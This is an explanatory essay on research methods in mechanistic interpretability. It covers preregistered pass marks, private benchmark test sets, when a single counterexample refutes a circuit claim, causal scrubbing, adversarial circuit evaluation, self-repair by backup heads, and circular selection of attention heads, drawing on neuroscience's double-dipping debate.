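The broadest proposal is Predict–Intervene–Validate, a three-stage procedure that Bugaud presented in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML.

1. Predict. The researcher derives a prediction from the proposed mechanism, registers it before generating the test data, and tests it on models that played no part in developing it.
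2. Intervene. The researcher alters the mechanism, by editing weights or holding activations fixed, and checks that larger changes have larger effects.
3. Validate. The researcher tests whether the claim still holds in conditions unlike the original ones, without retuning anything.

Bugaud fixed the pass mark in advance when testing Elman networks, a simple recurrent design much older than transformers. On 300 newly trained models, the prediction had 97.8% precision and 92.0% recall. Editing the proposed mechanism broke the behaviour in all 393 trials, and the claim held in all 160 trials at 12.5 times the original scale.

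Of 15 candidate hypotheses, 13 failed to meet thresholds that Bugaud had registered in advance. The thresholds could clearly reject hypotheses, while it is unclear whether many interpretability tests can. It is harder to judge how strict the thresholds were, since some of the 15 hypotheses may have been unlikely from the start. The design also suits claims about a population of models, because a researcher can train more models to test, but a claim about one attention head in Llama 3.1 8B can only be tested on that model.

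*Polymorphism Is Rotation*, by the independent researcher Jordan McCann, set four numerical limits for a complete account of a two-layer, 104,448-parameter transformer trained to track nested brackets.

| What the account must match | Limit | Result within one network |
|---|---|---|
| The network's predictions | Average divergence below 0.0001 | Missed, at 1.74 times the limit |
| Its weights | Largest mean squared error below 0.001 | Zero by construction |
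| Effects of patching single components | Correlation above 0.99 | Above 0.9995 by construction |
| Effects of ablating single components | Correlation above 0.99 | Passed by construction |

McCann gives a reason for each of the first two limits. The limit on predictions is close to the level of the model's own noise, and the limit on weights is roughly 1% of a typical weight.

Three of the four results are automatic because McCann changed parts of the plan. An earlier position piece called for a program compiled independently of the trained network. McCann instead built the account from the network's own weights, so it was bound to match them. The position piece also specified using attribution patching, a gradient-based shortcut, to predict patching effects. Across five training runs, the correlation between its predictions and the measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59, far below 0.99.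 McCann replaced it with integrated gradients, which mathematically equals the measured effect, apart from a small approximation error.

The paper acknowledges this and says those passes should not count as evidence. It treats comparisons between separately trained networks as the real test, and those correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69. But it calls a change to the training penalty the project's only deviation from the position piece, although the new program and the new predictor were deviations too. Fixing the limit at 0.99 gave no protection because the researcher could still replace the quantity it applied to.

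Attribution patching missed the limit, but the failure was informative because it showed that the method can be badly wrong on a fully trained network. The same happened in Pythia 70M, where the method's correlation with measured effects was 0.05. Under a vaguer standard, the best run's correlation of 0.59 might have passed for partial support.

### What happens after a failed screen

Pre-registered studies often begin by checking whether the model can do the task. In *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, Shan (2026) asked whether an operation carries over from one set of symbols to another in Qwen2.5 7B. For example, Shan took the difference between the model's internal states for "previous" and "next" on a number, added it to the state for "next" on a letter, and checked whether the answer moved towards the previous letter. In an early stage,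 the model gave exactly the right output on only 61% of 720 prompts, and 11 of 36 combinations met the standard, so Shan stopped before the planned causal experiment.

A later stage did include a causal experiment. Its new rules gave each of 36 candidates its own entry requirement, so most could drop out without stopping the study. Five candidates passed on the first set of prompts and three on a second set that Shan had kept sealed, but only one passed on both. The rules kept Shan from claiming the two that passed only on the sealed set.

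The surviving effect is smaller than it first appears. Adding the difference moved the answer 55% of the way to the target, but adding the difference for a wrong operation moved it about 29%. Shan then repeated the test with other software and got the same 12 effect estimates to the last digit. The repeat used the same model and inputs, so it mostly rules out a programming error.

*ObserverBench* (2026) reports a similar stop in a search for heads that help Qwen copy a value from its prompt. The plan required Qwen to choose correctly among three candidate values 95% of the time. Qwen reached 92.97%, so the researchers stopped before looking at any intervention results. They then wrote a second plan instead of lowering the threshold. It admitted only prompts on which Qwen already chose the right value by a clear margin, and 85% of 3,072 new prompts qualified.

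Restarting like this is legitimate because nobody had seen the results that mattered, but it changes the claim. The heads now explain how Qwen prefers the right value on prompts where it does prefer it. The paper states this, and reports that Qwen produces that value only 24.45% of the time in free generation on the unfiltered prompts. The record has to include both plans, because a reader who saw only the second would not know that the first had failed.

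### Whether registration suits an exploratory field

The main argument for registering a pass mark is that nobody can quietly weaken a claim that misses it. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* set a pass mark of 8.25 points and found a gain of 6.4, which could easily have been reported as an improvement if there had been no pass mark.

In the philosophy journal *Synthese*, Rubin (2025) argues that preregistration does not improve the evaluation of a test's severity. On Mayo's account, severity depends on the test, the result and the inference drawn from it, and the inference need not have been chosen in advance. So if a paper reports all three fully, a reader can work out how likely a false claim was to pass, regardless of when the researcher thought of the claim.

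This is right in principle, but it assumes the reader knows about every test the researcher ran. Someone who tries eight ablations and reports the one that passes has run a much weaker test than the paper suggests, and readers can't tell this from the reported result. Registration can supply the missing information, and so could a complete log of every run, if readers could trust it.

Many interpretability researchers would object to fixing a pass mark in advance because they are still working out what to look for and may register the wrong measurement. This happened in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), which predicts when small models will learn to continue repeated sequences but makes no claim about which part of the model implements that capability. Howe had registered a comparison between an early internal signal and a simple rule based on training loss, scored by how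 well each ranked 30 training runs. Both had a rank correlation of 0.977 with the true order, so the registered comparison showed no difference. But the internal signal typically gave 975 training steps of warning, while the loss rule gave only 50.

Howe reported the failed comparison alongside the new measure, then froze the forecasting rule and tested it on new runs. It predicted the timing correctly in all 10 runs with a wider model, where the registered pass mark was 7, and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. Four other lines of work met the criteria Howe had registered for abandoning them, and the paper reports those too. Researchers trying to localise a capability should likewise explore freely while searching for a head, and register only the test meant to confirm it.

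Plans can also change without losing their value if the researchers date the changes. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026), a study of the language model Mamba-2, the researchers registered a grid of interventions with their main predictions. They added two later experiments as timestamped amendments and listed separately the analyses they thought of during revision. When they repeated part of the work on a second collection of text, one pattern did not replicate, and they now describe that pattern as specific to the first collection.

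At an even earlier stage of work, researchers can record probabilities instead of pass marks. The researcher who posts as TurnTrout led a team studying a network that steers a mouse through mazes to find cheese. Team members wrote down their predictions before seeing the results, promised to publish either way, and invited readers to predict as well. One question was how likely they were to cut the network's cheese-finding by 50%, 70%, 90% or 99% through patching, while reducing how often it reached the top-right corner by no more than a quarter. A registration has to remove ambiguity, but some other questions were loosely worded, and a reader who answered them asked what "we will conclude" and "more promising" meant.

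### When the experiment takes minutes

A clinical trial takes years, so a plan dated before the first patient enrols almost certainly preceded the results. But ablating an attention head can take minutes, so a researcher could run the test, see that it passes, and register it that afternoon. Even an honest researcher may watch the results come in and stop when they look favourable. Checking a 5% significance test at five evenly spaced points, and stopping at the first significant result, raises the false positive rate to about 14%.

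Statistical methods can deal with early stopping. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes "anytime-valid" evaluations of causal claims, with error guarantees that hold whenever the researcher stops. But no statistical method can detect a test that someone ran before registering it. The best protection is to use data that did not exist when the test was registered, as Bugaud and Howe did by training new models.

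Who holds the record matters as well.

| Study | Where the plan was recorded |
|---|---|
| Bugaud | The abstract says "pre-registered" but names no registry |
| *Polymorphism Is Rotation* | The paper refers to an earlier position piece |
| Shan | A private audit trail, "not a public preregistration registry" |
| *ObserverBench* | A private commit (a saved version of the project's files) |
| *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* | A file to be released with the code |
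| Howe | A public chain of commits |

A private record can show the order in which a careful researcher worked, but readers have to take it on trust. The researcher could have kept several plans and shown only the successful one, and the date on a commit is easy to alter. Shan and *ObserverBench* both state that their records are not independent registrations. Researchers can fix this with very little effort by uploading the plan to a public registry or, to keep it secret until publication, posting a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that would no longer match if the plan changed.

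Even a public registry is a weak safeguard by the standards of other sciences. In a guide to preregistration for brain researchers, Binney and colleagues (2025) rank uploading a plan to a repository as the lightest form. Publishing the study protocol as a peer-reviewed paper is stronger, and the strongest is the Registered Report, where a journal reviews the introduction and methods before the study begins. Reviewers could then object to a lenient ablation or a low pass mark before the experiment is run. Journals that offer this format normally agree to publish whatever the result, so researchers also have much less reason to keep defending a failed claim. The obvious drawback for interpretability is delay, since a review might take months for an experiment that takes an afternoon.

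### A private test set

Researchers can also commit by letting someone else keep the test data. MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, includes public prompts for finding and testing circuits, but also has a private test set. Researchers upload their circuits to a portal, which scores them. For IOI, the private sentences use names and objects that don't appear in the public training or test sentences. The benchmark also fixes which altered prompt goes with each original, so participants can't pick a more favourable source for the patched activations.

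This stops researchers from running the test before they commit to an answer, which matters because the experiments are so easy to run. MIB also removes the need to choose a circuit size, because it scores each method at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and plots faithfulness against size. One measure is the area under this curve, which rewards circuits that do the task well. The other is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, which penalises a circuit as much for exceeding the model's score as for falling short of it.

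However, MIB ranks methods for finding circuits and does not supply a pass mark. Mueller and colleagues say the best and worst possible scores on a realistic network are hard to anticipate. The top method on the leaderboard could still produce circuits that leave out much of the mechanism. A private test set also loses some of its value each time a researcher submits, sees the score and adjusts the method. To test a single localisation claim this way, the researcher would have to submit a pass mark with the circuit, and the portal would have to score that claim only once.

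## When a single counterexample refutes a claim

A pass mark of 55% allows exceptions, but some localisation claims do not. One genuine failure refutes the claim that a circuit always gives the same answer as the full model, but not the claim that it usually does.

Suppose a researcher tests a circuit on 300 prompts drawn at random and finds no failures. A circuit that fails 1% of the time would still get through 300 prompts without a failure with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The clean result therefore rules out failure rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, and nothing lower. (For n prompts without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/n.)

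| Failures in 300 random prompts | "Always" | "At least 99% of the time" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not refuted, but the failure rate could be as high as 1.0% | Supported, though only just |
| 1 | Refuted | Not refuted; the failure rate could be as high as 1.6% |
| 7 | Refuted | Refuted at the 5% significance level |

One failure is little evidence against the 99% claim, because a circuit that fails exactly 1% of the time would fail on three of the 300 prompts on average. These figures assume the prompts were chosen at random. A researcher who finds a failure by searching for one has refuted the claim that the circuit never fails, but has learned little about how common failures are.

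A lucky guess can look like a counterexample to a claim that a component is necessary. A model that had lost the ability to identify indirect objects would still give the higher probability to the right one of two names about half the time, so a single correct answer after ablating a head doesn't show that the head is unnecessary. A correct answer to "47 + 36 =" is much better evidence against a claim of necessity, because a model is unlikely to guess 83 by chance.

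### Causal scrubbing

A hypothesis about how a network works implies that many changes to its activations would not affect its performance. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) presents a method that makes as many of these changes as possible at once. If performance drops, at least one of the changes mattered, which contradicts the hypothesis.

Redwood Research illustrates the method with a tiny network that takes three numbers. According to the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number is above 3, component B checks whether the second is, and component D outputs yes if either check succeeds. The third number and component C are irrelevant under this hypothesis. For the input (5, 6, 7), the test could go as follows.

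1. Start at the output and work backwards. Only D's yes-or-no answer should matter, so D's value can come from any input with the same answer, such as (8, 0, 4).
2. D's value depends on A and B. A's value can come from any input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) about the first number, such as (9, 2, 1), and B's from any input that agrees with it about the second, such as (1, 3, 6).
3. C's value can come from any input at all.
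4. The second and third numbers should be irrelevant to A, so replace those with numbers from a random input too. Do the same for the first and third numbers in B.
5. Run the network on this patchwork and score its answer against the right answer for (5, 6, 7). Repeat with many random choices and compare the average with the network's normal performance.

Redwood Research applied this to a small transformer that checks whether a string of brackets is balanced. The hypothesis was that two heads check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of each kind, while a third head checks that no bracket closes before it opens. The full hypothesis also specified how the heads get this information. It recovered 72% of the model's performance, where 100% is normal performance and 0% is performance with randomly shuffled labels. Two less detailed versions recovered 84% and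 88%. More detailed hypotheses tend to score lower because they permit more replacements.

A second test concerned induction heads in a two-layer model. In the standard account, the first layer records at each token which token came before it, and the induction head uses this to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. This hypothesis recovered only 35%. The researchers then revised it to let the head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, let the head receive more information from the first layer, and treat three first-layer heads as a special case. The revised hypothesis recovered 86%.

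Strictly speaking, even a score of 86% refutes the hypothesis, which implied that none of the replacements would matter. Redwood Research did not treat it as a refutation, and it acknowledges that being as strict as possible about replacements is inconsistent with accepting imperfect scores. A few months later, one of the researchers wrote of such scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." In a later review, he or she wrote that the results had helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability. Causal scrubbing doesn't reject every explanation, though. One commenter had applied it to published explanations of small networks that do modular arithmetic, and found that the explanations held up well.

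A high score can also be misleading. As with faithfulness, a hypothesis can score well by leaving out heads that work against the right answer. The method also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the dataset. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary make the hypothesis more specific in whatever way changes the score most.

### Adversarial circuit evaluation

Causal scrubbing produces an average, which doesn't show where the failures are. A method that keeps track of individual failures comes from uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*. They ran three of the circuits that Shi and colleagues also tested (IOI, docstring and greater-than), replacing whatever arrived along connections outside the circuit with values from a second prompt. For each pair of prompts they measured how far the circuit's output was from the model's with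 the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(M ‖ C) = Σ M(w) log(M(w) / C(w))

Here M(w) and C(w) are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to token w, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the two outputs are identical. If the model gave one token a probability of 100%, a divergence of 5 would mean the circuit gave that token a probability below 1%. The researchers ranked a million pairs for each circuit and examined the worst.

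They did this in two ways. In the main experiment, any prompt could supply the replacement values, so a sentence about a necklace in a restaurant might receive values from one about a drink in a garden. In the milder version, the two prompts matched in the same way as in the circuits' original tests. For IOI, this meant they had the same place and object.

| Circuit | Any replacement: average / worst | Matched replacement: average / 99th percentile / worst |
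|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 / 14.64 | 0.59 / 2.49 / 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 / 12.07 | 1.38 / 4.57 / 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 / 5.31 | 0.08 / 0.33 / 0.60 |

The worst IOI case in the main experiment was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model's top answer was "Tiffany", while the circuit's was "them". The replacement values came from a sentence in which Samuel and Adam went to the garden and Daniel gave a drink to someone, which "them" would naturally complete. The case contradicts a claim that the circuit reproduces the model's output. It less clearly contradicts a claim that the circuit chooses between the two names, because "them" is neither name.

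uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend unrestricted replacements on the grounds that nothing in Wang and colleagues' explanation depends on the place or the object. This is reasonable if the explanation is meant to cover the whole output. But predicting a name at all, rather than "them" or "the", may require information that the explanation never covered.

The failures with matched replacements are harder to dismiss. In all ten worst cases listed for IOI, the model gave the right name and the circuit repeated the giver's, as in "Jacob gave a necklace to Jacob". The giver's name also appeared in the replacement sentence in three of these cases, which might have caused the error, but not in the other seven.

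The researchers noticed that many of the worst cases in the main experiment involved romantic objects, and suggested that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. They found some support for this when they grouped all the sentences by object, since the results for "kiss" and "necklace" were especially bad. However, four of the ten worst cases, including the worst, involved a basketball, and another four were the same sentence about Justin giving Erica a kiss, with different replacements. The dataset also has only eight objects. The researchers left the search for a mechanism to future work.

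A circuit can diverge widely from the model without making an error. In the ten worst greater-than cases with unrestricted replacements, the circuit's top answer always matched the model's. The years in these prompts ended in high numbers such as 94, which allow few correct answers, and the replacements came from years ending in 01, which allow almost any. The circuit therefore spread its probability more widely than the model. Ranking cases by divergence is a good way to find possible counterexamples, but someone still has to check whether each one contradicts the claim.

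### When the test may be at fault

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. A prediction also depends on assumptions about the instruments and the conditions, so if it fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the result doesn't show which. The philosopher W. V. Quine made a broader version of the argument in 1951. Mechanistic Validity applies this reasoning to a component whose ablation has little effect. The component may not belong to the circuit, the ablation may have been unsuitable, or the prompts may not have engaged the mechanism.

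This is the main objection to letting one counterexample decide, and it is serious because assumptions about ablation often turn out to be false. But defenders can easily abuse it, so it counts only if they name a particular assumption that someone can test separately. Self-repair is the best-studied example.

### Self-repair

An ablation test normally relies on the rest of the model working as it did before. But suppose a model has two components, A and B, and either can do most of the computation needed to add two numbers.

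| Components removed | Sums the model gets right |
|---|---|
| None | 96% |
| A | 94% |
| B | 95% |
| A and B | 2% |

Removing either component alone lowers performance by at most 2 percentage points, but removing both lowers it by 94. How much B matters therefore depends on A, since removing B lowers performance by 1 point when A is present and by 92 points when A is absent.

A drop of only 2 points when A is removed refutes the claim that A is necessary, even if self-repair explains why the drop is so small. The weaker claim that the model normally uses A could still be true, because other parts may compensate once A is removed.

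Wang and colleagues found this pattern in the IOI circuit, and other researchers have since found it well beyond that task. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements. They compared the damage from ablating a layer with the layer's direct effect, which is how much its own output adds to the logit of the answer. For most prompts and layers the damage was smaller than the direct effect, although they had expected it to be at least as large because ablating a layer should also disrupt later ones. In their examples, when they ablated one attention layer, a later one increased its contribution and partly made up for the loss. The developers had trained the model without dropout, a technique that disables random parts of a network during training, so dropout did not cause this compensation.

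Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single attention heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. They define self-repair as

self-repair = change in the answer's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda think circuit discovery will often still work, because a few components matter so much more than the others that they rank near the top even when their effects are substantially underestimated. Components of borderline importance are more likely to be missed.

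Part of what this formula measures may come from a later component that had been cancelling some of the head's output. If the head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both contributions and the logit falls by only 0.3. The formula counts the other 0.7 as self-repair, although the model has no substitute for the head. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall et al., 2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the IOI task to two heads that normally push down the answer's logit and do so less when the Name Movers are ablated.

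A third source of self-repair is LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the model converts it to logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so LayerNorm amplifies whatever is left. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair.

A researcher who defends a claim by appealing to a backup should therefore show that the backup exists. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) do this for the IOI circuit in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. When they removed the three Name Movers from GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight Backup Name Movers rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. They also removed the Name Movers while holding the backup heads at their normal outputs, so the backups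 could not respond. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, which is good evidence that the backups' response had made up for part of the loss.

Their paper also provides a way to search for backups that nobody has identified yet. For a set of removed components S and each remaining component u, they calculate

growth(u) = size of u's effect with S removed − size of u's effect with S in place

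where u's effect is the change in the model's output when u is ablated. A component whose effect grows sharply once S is gone is a likely backup. This takes only two ablation measurements per component, however many components S contains. When S was the three Name Movers, a randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time. The best method that measured only the intact model managed 67%. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in single-component measurements of an intact model, so ablating heads one at a time can't rule backups out.

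The ranking could merely reflect how badly the model had been disrupted. A control test therefore removed 16 other sets of three heads, chosen because removing them caused similar disruption. With those sets removed, the success rate fell to about 40%, slightly worse than chance. The method performed much less well on other mechanisms. In 12 further tests, the ranking agreed with a direct measure of repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method is better for listing candidate components than for identifying which one is responsible.

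### States the model never enters

An ablation can also produce a combination of activations that no real input would produce. Rushing and Nanda point out that the model wasn't trained to handle such states, so it may behave erratically. The part of self-repair due to LayerNorm seems to be a side effect of the ablation, although they assumed when they first discovered self-repair that models had learned it.

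Some ablations create this side effect more often than others. For one head in a small Pythia model, on the tokens where the head had the most effect, LayerNorm amplified the rest of the stream in 100% of cases after zero ablation, 98.75% after mean ablation and 90.66% after resample ablation. For a head in the same layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the logit of the right answer even though the head had been raising it too. A researcher who tried only zero ablation could take this as a counterexample to the claim that the head contributes. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or keeping LayerNorm's scaling fixed. When Gong and colleagues fixed the scaling, their method's success rate at finding the backup heads rose from 94% to 98%, so LayerNorm was not the reason those heads had appeared to matter.

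Resampling makes each replacement realistic on its own, but not necessarily in combination with the others. Redwood Research's test of its full hypothesis about the bracket checker mixed values from up to 51 different inputs in a single run. If the hypothesis is right, this mixing shouldn't matter, so a drop in performance counts against it. But the drop could come from an interaction that never arises on real inputs, in which case the hypothesis might still be a good description of how the model normally works.

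### When a counterexample is decisive

A single counterexample should be enough to reject a claim if it meets four conditions.

1. It lies within the claim's scope. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests the IOI circuit on variants of the original prompts, including some that repeat both names. A failure on those would not contradict a claim about sentences that repeat only one.
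2. It repeats. Running the same prompt with the same replacement values will simply give the same result, so the researcher needs to vary something. McGrath and colleagues found that the effect of a resample ablation varied a lot with the prompt that supplied the values, and they used 15 of them.
3. A positive control shows that the test was sensitive. If an ablation had no effect, the same procedure must be able to detect a component that is known to matter. Quirke's failed transfers fall short here, because the controls did not show that the method could detect an operation in those heads. If a circuit broke down instead, the researcher needs to show that the procedure doesn't break correct circuits as well.
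4. If the counterexample is a missing effect, the researcher has looked for backups. This means ablating the component together with the most likely substitutes and comparing the result with ablating the substitutes alone. The condition doesn't apply to a claim that the component is strictly necessary, which a working backup refutes.

The search for backups can't be exhaustive. Even with the eight known backup heads included, the IOI circuit still responds differently from the full model when the Name Movers are removed. Gong and colleagues measured a gap of 0.30 between the two responses, compared with 0.47 without the backups. A reasonable rule is that the critic should search once, with a method that can find dormant components. After that, anyone who still believes in a hidden backup should have to find it.

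The failures of the IOI circuit with matched replacements come close to meeting all the conditions that apply. The sentences are from the original task, and the same error occurs with different names, places and objects. The procedure doesn't break every circuit, since the greater-than circuit never diverged from the model by more than 0.60. Nobody removed anything from the circuit, so missing backups are not an issue. The failures therefore refute the claim that this circuit always picks the right name under this ablation, but not the claim that it usually does, because half of all pairs had a divergence of 0.42 or less.

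### Revising a claim or rescuing it

Researchers usually want to amend a claim that has failed, and they should be allowed to. In 1970, the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge such amendments. As Mechanistic Validity summarises his view, a research programme is progressive if it predicts new facts beyond the data that inspired it, and degenerating if it doesn't. A fair revision therefore makes predictions that the old claim did not, which the researcher tests on new cases, rather than only explaining away the failure.

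The claim that three Name Movers copy the name to the output seemed doubtful when removing them did so little damage. Wang and colleagues explained the result by identifying backup heads that take over. This was a fair revision because naming specific heads made further predictions possible, whereas saying only that something else must have taken over would have just protected the claim. The backup heads should respond more strongly as more Name Movers are removed, and preventing their response should hurt performance. Gong and colleagues confirmed both predictions.

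Rushing and Nanda report that on more general text, the Backup Name Movers also move names while the regular ones are still working. They suggest that these heads may not be dedicated backups, and that any head able to move a name does so if no earlier head has. "Backup" describes what these heads do in IOI sentences, but the revised claim would need revising again if it were about their role in the model as a whole.

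Redwood Research's induction hypothesis is harder to classify. The revision that raised its score from 35% to 86% included specific ideas, such as matching three tokens instead of one, which other experiments could test. But the revision also let information travel by more routes. This reduces the number of replacements the hypothesis permits, which tends to raise the score whether or not the extra routes matter, so the improvement is weaker evidence than it looks. A better test would be to predict in advance how a different induction model will behave.

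The same standard applies to the suggestion that the IOI circuit fails in romantic contexts. Someone could revise the claim to say that the circuit works except with romantic objects. The revised claim predicts failures with a bouquet or a love letter but not with a hammer, which would be quick to check. Adding "and basketballs" to the exceptions because of the four cases already found would be an ad hoc rescue of the claim.

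Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict*, a page on how to record a refuted claim, treats the revised version as a new claim. It asks researchers to state the original claim, the evidence against it and whatever remains valid, since a refutation is usually partial. Tests that the original claim passed shouldn't automatically count as support for the new one. Evidence used to choose the revision can't also test it, so researchers need to test the revised claim on prompts, and preferably models, that they didn't use to revise it.

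## How the choice of test cases can favour the claim

A researcher who has just found an attention head by searching needs to test it on new prompts, just as one who has revised a failed claim does. If they chose the head because ablating it hurt the model's performance on certain prompts, and they measure the effect on those same prompts, they are almost certain to find one. A researcher can also favour the claim by keeping only the prompts that the model gets right, writing them all from one template, choosing an easy task or a convenient model, or reporting the metric that gave the best result. Readers then see mainly the studies that found the effect they were looking for.

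### How luck selects a useless head

Suppose a model has 1,024 attention heads, as Llama 3.1 8B does, and a researcher ablates each in turn on 100 questions, half of which the intact model answers correctly. Suppose also that none of the heads is involved in the task. Each ablation still disturbs the model slightly and changes ten of its answers, and each change is equally likely to turn a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. On average, removing a head therefore does not change the model's accuracy.

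The chance that all ten changes go from right to wrong is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Among 1,024 heads, the researcher can therefore expect about one that seems to lower the model's accuracy by 10 percentage points, and about ten more that seem to lower it by 8 (nine changes for the worse and one for the better). A significance test on the best head, using the same 100 questions, gives a p-value of about 0.001. That would be strong evidence if the researcher had named the head before looking at the results, but it is no evidence when the head was picked as the best of 1,024, because chance alone produces about one result this extreme.

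On 100 new questions, ablating the same head again changes ten answers, with a coin toss deciding whether each goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The expected drop in score is now zero, and the score stays the same or rises 62% of the time.

A larger search set reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With 2,000 questions, and a tenth of the answers still changing, chance alone would make the top-ranked head appear to account for a little over 2 points. A separate test is therefore most important when the search set is small. Bair and colleagues searched with 100 questions at a time, then tested their heads on full benchmarks.

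Luck also exaggerates the importance of heads that do matter. If removing a head lowers the score by 4 points on average, the head is most likely to rank first on a set of questions where removing it happens to lower the score by 8 or 10. The effect will then shrink on new questions even though the claim is true, so a smaller effect the second time is no reason to reject the claim.

### Circular analysis in neuroscience

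Brain researchers ran into this problem on a large scale. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records a signal related to blood oxygen in tens or hundreds of thousands of small cubes of the brain, called voxels. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, noticed that many studies reported correlations between brain activity and personality that were too high to be believable. Noisy measurements put a ceiling on any correlation:

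observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure A × reliability of measure B)

Vul and colleagues estimated that personality questionnaires have a reliability of no more than about 0.8 and fMRI about 0.7. Even a perfect relationship should therefore produce a measured correlation of about 0.75. Yet one study of 13 people reported a correlation of 0.88 between distress at social rejection and activity in one brain region, and another reported 0.96 for proneness to anxiety.

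A survey asked the researchers behind 55 brain-imaging articles how they had calculated their correlations, and 53 replied. In 28 cases, the researchers had calculated the correlation separately for each voxel, kept the voxels where it was high, and reported the correlation for those voxels from the same data. Quoting the 10-point drop for whichever of 1,024 attention heads happened to show the largest drop is the same mistake.

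In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) used the term "double dipping" for using one dataset both to select what to analyse and to analyse it. According to the journalist Sharon Begley, in *Brain Imaging and (More) Voodoo, But Politer*, they found it in 57 of the 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals had published in a year. In a simulation on the website of MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, a simulated brain region responded equally to two conditions. When the researchers used the same data to draw the region's boundary and to compare the conditions, they found a significant difference (p < 0.01). When they drew the boundary from independent data, the distortion disappeared.

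Other neuroscientists disputed how bad the problem was. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, thought the argument was overstated and objected that it cast suspicion on sound methods for testing whether an effect exists. They have a point, because a researcher who corrects for the number of voxels can legitimately conclude that some effect exists, but the correction doesn't make the reported size of the effect accurate. Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but mainly blamed small samples combined with strict thresholds. In a small study, only a very large observed correlation can pass a strict threshold, so most that pass are overestimates.

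Yarkoni's explanation applies directly to a search that scores a thousand heads on a hundred prompts and keeps the top five. Interpretability researchers have less excuse for small samples than neuroscientists did, since running another hundred prompts costs almost nothing, unlike another hundred brain scans.

### Prompts the model gets right

New prompts don't help if the researcher filters them in the same way as the old ones. The most common filter keeps only prompts that the model answers correctly. Choosing a task at which the model rarely fails, as researchers often do, has a similar effect. GPT-2 small picks the right name in about 99% of indirect object identification (IOI) sentences, so a circuit that always picked the right name would match the model almost perfectly, even though it would reproduce none of the model's errors.

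Zhang, Geng and colleagues looked at that remaining 1% in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, a preprint from September 2026. Their test for IOI had three steps.

1. They generated 100,000 sentences and recorded which of the two names GPT-2 small preferred in each. It was wrong in 884.
2. They ran each circuit on all 884 errors and on 10,000 of the sentences that the model got right.
3. They counted how often the circuit chose the same name as the model, separately for the two groups.

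The test compares the circuit's choice with the model's, whether or not the model's is correct. If the model wrongly chooses "John" and the circuit correctly chooses "Mary", that counts as a disagreement.

Under mean ablation, Wang and colleagues' hand-built circuit and three circuits found by automated methods agreed with the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the sentences it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. The automated methods searched for circuits that match the model's whole output distribution, so their objective did not favour right answers.

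Zhang and colleagues compared three kinds of ablation on the hand-built circuit. The third, optimal ablation, replaces each missing component's output with a constant trained to bring the circuit's output as close as possible to the model's. The faithfulness scores use the normalised formula and new sentences, so they aren't comparable with the 87% that Wang and colleagues reported.

| Ablation | Faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
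|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Resample | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Optimal | 0.906 | About 100% | 10.0% |

With mean ablation, the circuit agrees with the model on nearly 99% of all sentences, but this average mostly reflects sentences the model gets right, because its errors are so rare. The circuit reproduces only 15% of those errors and gives the right answer on the other 85%. Tossing a coin would reproduce half of them, since there are only two names to choose from. Resample ablation raises the share of errors reproduced to 40.6%, but the circuit then also disagrees with the model on almost 9% of the sentences the model gets right. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the circuit becoming less reliable.

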